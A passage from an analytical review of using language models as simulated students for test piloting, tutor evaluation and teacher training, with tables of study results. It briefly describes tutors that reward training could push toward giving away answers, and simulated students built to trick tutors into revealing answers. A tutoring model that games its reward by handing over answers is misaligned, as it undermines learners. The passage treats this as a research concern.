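For SMART's reading result (r = 0.67), this is about 0.8. One answer from a student of suitable ability provides about 0.2, so the simulation is worth about four such students for each question. A correlation of 0.82 would be worth about ten. The calculation assumes that the test maker already knows the students' abilities from other questions, but these estimates would have to be too low by a large factor for simulation to replace a pilot with 300 people.

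Simulated answers can still be useful before a pilot. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* found correlations too low for the predictions to replace a pilot, but recommends using them to flag questions that may be unusually easy or hard. It also suggests combining them with real answers when those are scarce. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues cite a study in which an equal mixture of human and synthetic answers gave more accurate estimates. Any cost savings depend on how much better the mixture is than the human answers alone.

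Pass rates are harder to estimate because a correlation does not show whether the overall level is right. Suppose over-knowledge makes every simulated student perform k units above the assigned ability. The chance of a correct answer becomes:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + k − b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − (b − k))))

Every question then looks k units easier than it is. The questions stay in the same order of difficulty, but if k = 2, a question that 27% of average students can answer looks like one that 73% can. The simulated pupils in Balog and Bakken's study got near-perfect scores, which is an error of this kind. Li and colleagues likewise found that models' difficulty ratings clustered too closely together and towards the easy end.

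If k were the same for every question, a test maker could estimate it from a few questions with known pass rates and correct the rest. But a model may know the answer to one hard question and not to another, so k probably varies, which would also disturb the ranking. Acquaye and colleagues' high correlations suggest that k varied only modestly across their maths questions, but they do not measure how far the simulated pass rates were from the real ones. Before using simulated pass rates, a test maker would need to know their average error, in percentage points, on questions that were not used to estimate k.

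The evidence is weakest that simulated students can predict which wrong options real students choose. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, simulated and real students had the same most popular wrong option on between 31% and 47% of questions, depending on the model. The researchers compare this with a chance level of 25% for four-option questions. Since only three of the four options are wrong, the chance level should be about 33%, and the weakest models did no better than that.

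*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for reading comprehension. Simulated students identified the most popular wrong option for 53.9% of questions, compared with 34.9% by chance. This could help an exam writer spot a wrong option that hardly anyone would choose. However, the simulation did not show which wrong options attract weaker students and which attract stronger ones. A teacher would need to know that to diagnose a misconception from a wrong answer.

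## Simulated students in the evaluation of tutors

Simulated students can show a developer within hours which of two versions of a tutoring program teaches better, before any pupil uses either. But they are useful for this only if they react differently to good and bad teaching, and many language models prompted to act as students hardly do.

### Two tutors that look the same

Suppose a developer compares two tutors by giving each one 100 simulated students with misconceptions and counting how many reach the correct answer. Tutor A works out why a student got a problem wrong and explains the mistake. Tutor B says only that the answer is wrong and asks for another try.

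If Qwen3 80B Instruct plays the students, we can predict the result from the flip rates that Do and colleagues measured on the Malrule problems after targeted and generic feedback. The second row of the table is an invented example of students who need the explanation.

| Students | Correct with Tutor A | Correct with Tutor B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 95 | 93 | 2 |
| Invented students | 70 | 15 | 55 |

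The tutors look equally good with Qwen as the student. A third tutor that confidently explained the wrong mistake would look just as good, with 94 correct answers.

More conversations would not solve this. By the usual statistical standards, the developer would need about 2,200 conversations per tutor to detect a difference between 95% and 93%, whereas she needed only about ten with the invented students. She could run that many simulated conversations, but they would only measure Qwen's behavior more precisely.

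The problem gets worse if she also trains the tutor on these students. Suppose the tutor gets 1 point when a student reaches the right answer and loses 0.05 for a long reply. Explaining the mistake then scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average, while "try again" scores 0.93, so training would teach the tutor to stop explaining. With the invented students, explaining would score 0.65 and "try again" would score 0.15.

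A simulator can also make diagnosis seem more important than it is. If its students changed their answers only after being told what their mistake was, a tutor that only retaught the method would fail with all of them. Yet in the algebra studies that Nicolson described, reteaching worked as well as explaining the error.

### Training an assistant on the wrong users

The best evidence that the choice of simulator affects real people comes from outside education. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, changing only the simulated user that each copy talked to. The simplest simulator was a larger Qwen model prompted to play a user with a particular goal. Another used the same larger model, first fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT.

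They then tested each assistant with both kinds of simulated user. Language models scored the conversations, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Assistant | Score with role-played users | Score with fine-tuned users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| After training with role-played users | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| After training with fine-tuned users | 88.7 | 82.5 |

A developer who tested the assistant only on the role-played users would conclude that both kinds of training had improved it equally, by 20 points.

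The researchers checked this with 283 people, who each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At every turn, they chose between replies from two of the three assistants, shown side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with role-played users over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with fine-tuned users 58.1% of the time over the untrained one and 57.3% of the time over the one trained with role-played users. The role-played users had not detected either of these modest preferences.

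More elaborate role-play helped somewhat. Suh and colleagues also tried starting each conversation with a real person's first message and giving the simulated users personality traits, such as impatience. On WildBench, which has 1,024 real conversations and a checklist for each, the untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items. This rose to 53.6% after training with the simplest role-play, 57.7% with personalities and 61.5% with fine-tuned users. Using a larger model for the role-play made no clear difference, but a larger fine-tuned model produced a better assistant. Of the assistants trained with role-play, the human participants tried only the one from the simplest version, so they might have had a weaker preference, or none, if they had tried the one trained with personalities instead.

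On maths and coding tasks, the two kinds of training did not produce significantly different results. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on these tasks depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. This is only slightly reassuring for maths tutors, which can usually solve the problem already but have to respond well to someone who can't. The participants also chose the replies they liked, and pupils may well like a tutor that does their homework for them.

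### Whether students use the feedback

Counting correct answers can hide how a student used a tutor's advice. A student may ignore half of it and misapply the rest. In *PARASTUDENT*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate how students used a tutor's advice in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed an automatic test, an AI tutor commented on it, and the student could revise and resubmit as often as needed.

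The researchers fine-tuned two open models to write a student's next version of a program from the earlier versions and the tutor's comments. They trained the models on data from 445 students in one semester and tested them on data from 479 students in another. For each sentence of feedback, GPT-4.1 judged whether it had influenced the next version and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. For example, if a student acted on two of a comment's four sentences and applied only one correctly, half the feedback was relevant and half of the relevant feedback was successful.

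The researchers averaged these scores over all of a student's attempts at a problem. They checked whether the simulated scores could identify cases where the real score was above the median, using problems the models had not seen in training. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case from the upper group gets a higher simulated score than one from the lower group, and guessing would give 0.5.

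| Simulator | AUC, student acted on the feedback | AUC, student applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and two other prompted models | 0.76–0.77 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Better of the two fine-tuned models | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The prompted models were nearly as good at predicting whether students would act on the advice, but little better than guessing at predicting whether the students would succeed. From the first attempt, the models' programs passed far more of the automatic tests than the students' programs did. A tutor would therefore look fine when tested on these models even if students could not apply its advice.

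An AUC of 0.80 doesn't show that the simulator can choose the better of two tutors. The same AI tutor wrote the feedback in both semesters, and the simulator had each student's real earlier programs. It could have scored well partly by recognising struggling students who would have misapplied almost any advice. A more direct test would give the simulator the same unfinished program twice, once with feedback from each of two tutors, and compare its revisions with those of real students who had received one or the other.

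Niousha and colleagues propose a more limited use, in which the simulator helps instructors decide which feedback to review before students see it. This seems reasonable, because an instructor can overrule the simulator. The study's data come from a single course, so instructors of another course would need to check the simulator on their own students first.

### Students who guess or give up

Most simulated students keep working, even though real students sometimes stop. Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, simulated five states. An engaged student works normally. A student who is gaming the system guesses quickly or clicks through the hints to get the answer. A wheel-spinning student keeps trying the same skill without mastering it. An off-task student stops working for several minutes, and a mixed session combines such behaviours.

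The researchers took their rules for identifying these states from earlier research. For instance, a wrong answer in under two seconds counts as gaming. Two people labelled 100 real sessions and agreed on 84, and the rules' label matched theirs in 68 of those 84. Gaming was the hardest to identify. Of the 21 sessions that the rules labelled as gaming, the two people labelled only 9 as gaming and another 7 as wheel-spinning.

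Five language models then acted as tutors. Each had 40 conversations with students in each state, for a total of 1,000. GPT-4o-mini rated how relevant the tutor's replies were, how well they supported the student's next step and how well they brought a disengaged student back to work. It combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

The tutors' average scores changed by only about 0.01 to 0.03 between student states, well below the 0.10 that the researchers had set as a meaningful difference. The ranking of the five tutors did not change, even when the researchers doubled the length of the conversations.

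Changing the judge made more difference. When Claude 3.5 Haiku rescored 200 of the conversations, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.80. With five tutors and no ties, two separate pairs of neighbouring tutors must have swapped places, so the top or bottom tutor changed. Both judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also among the tutors, which could have biased their scores.

The stable ranking gives little support to the idea that developers can ignore disengaged students, because the judge rated only what the tutors wrote, and a polite, relevant reply can earn a good rating even if the student keeps guessing. The ratings were also imperfect. The judge's relevance scores at first had a correlation of only 0.33 with human scores, which rose to 0.61 after Meng and Lin reworded the criterion.

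The simulated states may also have been too similar to each other. A classifier could identify the intended state from the behaviour of a prompted GPT-4o 76.2% of the time, but only 30.4% of the time for a fine-tuned Qwen model, compared with 20% for guessing. The Qwen model's response times, however, were much closer to those of real students. Testing how a tutor handles wheel-spinning requires simulated students who are both realistic and recognisably wheel-spinning, and neither simulator clearly met both requirements.

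### A chess tutor trained on simulated players

*StudentSim* includes a test of whether a better simulated student produces a better tutor. The tutor started as a language model that the researchers had trained to explain chess moves. Each exercise used a position in which a real player had made a bad move. The tutor wrote advice, a simulated player read it and chose a new move, and the tutor earned a reward if a chess engine rated the new move higher than the old one.

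The researchers trained one tutor with GPT-5.4 as the player and another with their own simulator, fine-tuned on records from 100 real players. They kept the original tutor for comparison. Eight competitive chess players then rated the tutors' advice without knowing which tutor had written it, producing 74 sets of ratings across 30 positions.

| Tutor | No seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Suits a student who prefers questions (1–5) |
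|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The experts clearly preferred the tutor trained with StudentSim. The three strongest players, all rated 2000 or higher, also ranked it first on all three measures.

However, the two training methods differed in more than the simulated player. The StudentSim reward also included two automatic checks that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. One reduced the reward if the tutor's advice misdescribed the board, and the other reduced it if the advice did not teach by asking questions.

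These checks could have a large effect. If the new move is better by 500 centipawns, or about five pawns, the basic reward is tanh(500/500) = 0.76. The style check multiplies this by exp(−2(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the advice teaches through questions. The reward stays at 0.76 if p is 1 and falls to 0.10 if p is 0.

The biggest improvements were in the two things the checks reward, accuracy and suiting a student who prefers questions. The quality of guidance depends on them less directly, and the lead over the GPT-5.4 version was only 0.23 points there. The results therefore support the training method as a whole, but don't show how much the simulated student contributed.

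The style check may also have kept the tutor from learning to give away the move. As a player, GPT-5.4 found the right move 97% of the time when a tutor explained the correction directly, but only 52% of the time when the tutor asked leading questions. Without a style check, a tutor trained with such a player gets more reward for giving away the move. This might explain why the GPT-5.4 version suited the student who prefers questions even less than the original tutor did.

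The researchers argue that a closed model such as GPT-5.4 can't support these checks, because the checks read the simulator's internal activity. But the checks assess only the tutor's advice, so the researchers could have used GPT-5.4 to choose the moves and their own simulator to check the advice. Training one tutor that way, and another with StudentSim but no checks, would separate the effect of the simulator's moves from the effect of the checks.

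They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and do not claim to have built the best chess tutor. They chose chess because an engine can measure precisely how much a move improves, and they note that other subjects would need their own rewards. They also used the simulator trained on all the players together, so the result doesn't show whether simulating each student separately is useful. No human students learned chess from any of the tutors.

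### How strong the evidence is

In a review of research on language-model tutors, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, distinguish five levels of evidence. They assigned each of 88 studies to the highest level it reached:

| Level | What the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Whether one component or reply works | 12 |
| E2 | Whether the teaching is good, according to people or automatic judges | 49 |
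| E3 | What happens next in the task or conversation | 17 |
| E4 | Whether real learners improve | 9 |
| E5 | Whether they remember it later or can apply it to new material | 1 |

The levels rank studies by the strength of the claims they can support about learning, but a careful E2 study may be better research than a weak E4 one. The chess ratings are E2 evidence. Even a perfect result with simulated students could not place a tutor above E3, because E4 requires real learners.

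The difference between the levels matters in practice. Adak and colleagues cite a tutoring system called Ruffle&Riley, which increased students' engagement but did not significantly improve their short-term learning compared with reading. They also cite a five-month school trial in which students did better on an unassisted final exam after a tutor adapted the order of their exercises to them.

The review lists five ways in which simulated students can distort results, and what to check for each:

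| Hazard | What goes wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fake confusion | The student sounds confused without lacking any knowledge, or recovers too quickly | Whether errors last as long as real students' errors |
| Competence or answer leakage | The student uses knowledge or answers it should not have | What information the simulator receives, and whether its answers fit its assigned ability |
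| Profile leakage | The profile dictates replies directly | How replies change when one detail of the profile changes |
| Simulator–judge circularity | Related models play the student and score the tutor | Whether other models and independent people agree |
| Unrealistic learning | Single replies are plausible, but the student asks for help, persists or learns unlike a real one | Whole conversations, compared with real tutoring |

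Adak and colleagues say that each of these makes the tutor look better than it is. This is usually true of the first four, but unrealistic learning can also make a tutor look worse, for example if the simulated student stays stuck after an explanation that would help most children.

They also distinguish three kinds of accuracy. A simulator can make the same errors as real students, have the right overall level of ability, or change its behaviour as real students do when the tutor does something different. The third kind matters most for comparing tutors. Qwen could start with the same wrong answer as a real student and still make Tutor A and Tutor B look the same by responding to both in the same way. According to Scarlatos and colleagues, hardly any work on simulated students has carefully measured how closely the simulations resemble real students.

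### Screening tutors before a trial

Even simulated students that do not learn realistically can reveal many faults in a tutor, such as making arithmetic mistakes, giving away answers, forgetting what the student said or repeating the same hint. Finding these faults early spares real pupils bad lessons.

A tutor's failures with simulated students are more informative than its successes. If it can't help a cooperative simulated student who already knows the answer, something is probably wrong with the tutor, but we learn very little if it succeeds.

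Before using simulated students to compare tutors, a developer should test them on tutors of known quality. One tutor could explain the mistake the student made, another could explain a mistake the student didn't make, and a third could only say "try again". If the first tutor doesn't score higher than the other two, the simulated students can't be trusted for harder comparisons. A fourth tutor that only states the answer would show whether the scoring rewards giving answers away.

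She should also repeat the comparison with a different simulator, preferably one fine-tuned on data from real students, and with a judge unrelated to the tutors. Suh and colleagues found weaknesses with a second simulator that had not appeared with the first, and they suggest this as a cheap check before testing with people. A person should read a sample of the conversations too, particularly those that decided the ranking.

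The final comparison still needs real pupils. If one tutor helps 65% of pupils correct a mistake and another helps 50%, a trial needs about 170 pupils per tutor to detect the difference reliably. Screening can reduce the number of tutors in the trial, but not the number of pupils needed for each.

### Stress tests

Some tests use deliberately extreme students. Adak and colleagues describe work in which simulated students try to persuade or trick a tutor into revealing answers. These students don't have to be typical, because one success proves that the tutor has a weakness.

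If simulated pupils fail to trick a tutor into giving answers, that is weaker evidence than if they succeed, because real pupils may think of tricks the simulated ones never tried. Developers should therefore test many different strategies, including some collected from real pupils, and ask people to try as well. The share of tricks that succeed doesn't show how often pupils will get answers out of the tutor, because that also depends on how often they try.

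Simulated disengaged students can serve the same purpose if they behave as intended. Before using them, the developer should check that people can tell a guessing student from one who is genuinely stuck. The test should record whether the student starts working properly again, as well as rating the tutor's reply. The developer would still need data from real disengaged pupils to know whether they recover in the same circumstances.

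### Rehearsal for teachers

Trainee teachers can try the same lesson several times with a simulated pupil without confusing a real child, and a mentor can stop the conversation to discuss it. The trainees can practise asking open questions, giving a child time to explain and explaining ideas simply. Do and colleagues cite research that found a strong association between teachers' knowledge of common misconceptions and how much their pupils learn, beyond the teachers' knowledge of the subject. Practice at diagnosing misconceptions could therefore be very valuable.

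Prompted simulators are least reliable for practice in diagnosis. With Qwen3 80B Instruct as the pupil, nearly every diagnosis by a trainee tutor would seem correct. This could be worse than no practice, because the trainee might become more confident without improving.

Before trainees use a simulated pupil, a training programme should test it by offering wrong diagnoses and by asking it to try again without giving a hint. It should also run these tests in the middle of long conversations, where simulated pupils reveal more knowledge than they do in answers to single questions. Experienced teachers should hold some of these conversations and mark where the pupil stops behaving like a child. If the pupil doesn't maintain the misconception, trainees can still use it to practise asking questions, as long as a mentor who knows the intended misconception judges their diagnosis.

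The programme also needs to find out whether the practice carries over to real children. Before trainees enter a classroom, the programme could give them real pupils' written work and ask them to identify the mistakes and predict how each pupil would answer the next few problems. Comparing them with trainees who had spent the same time studying real pupils' work would show whether practising with the simulated pupil had helped them more than that study would have.
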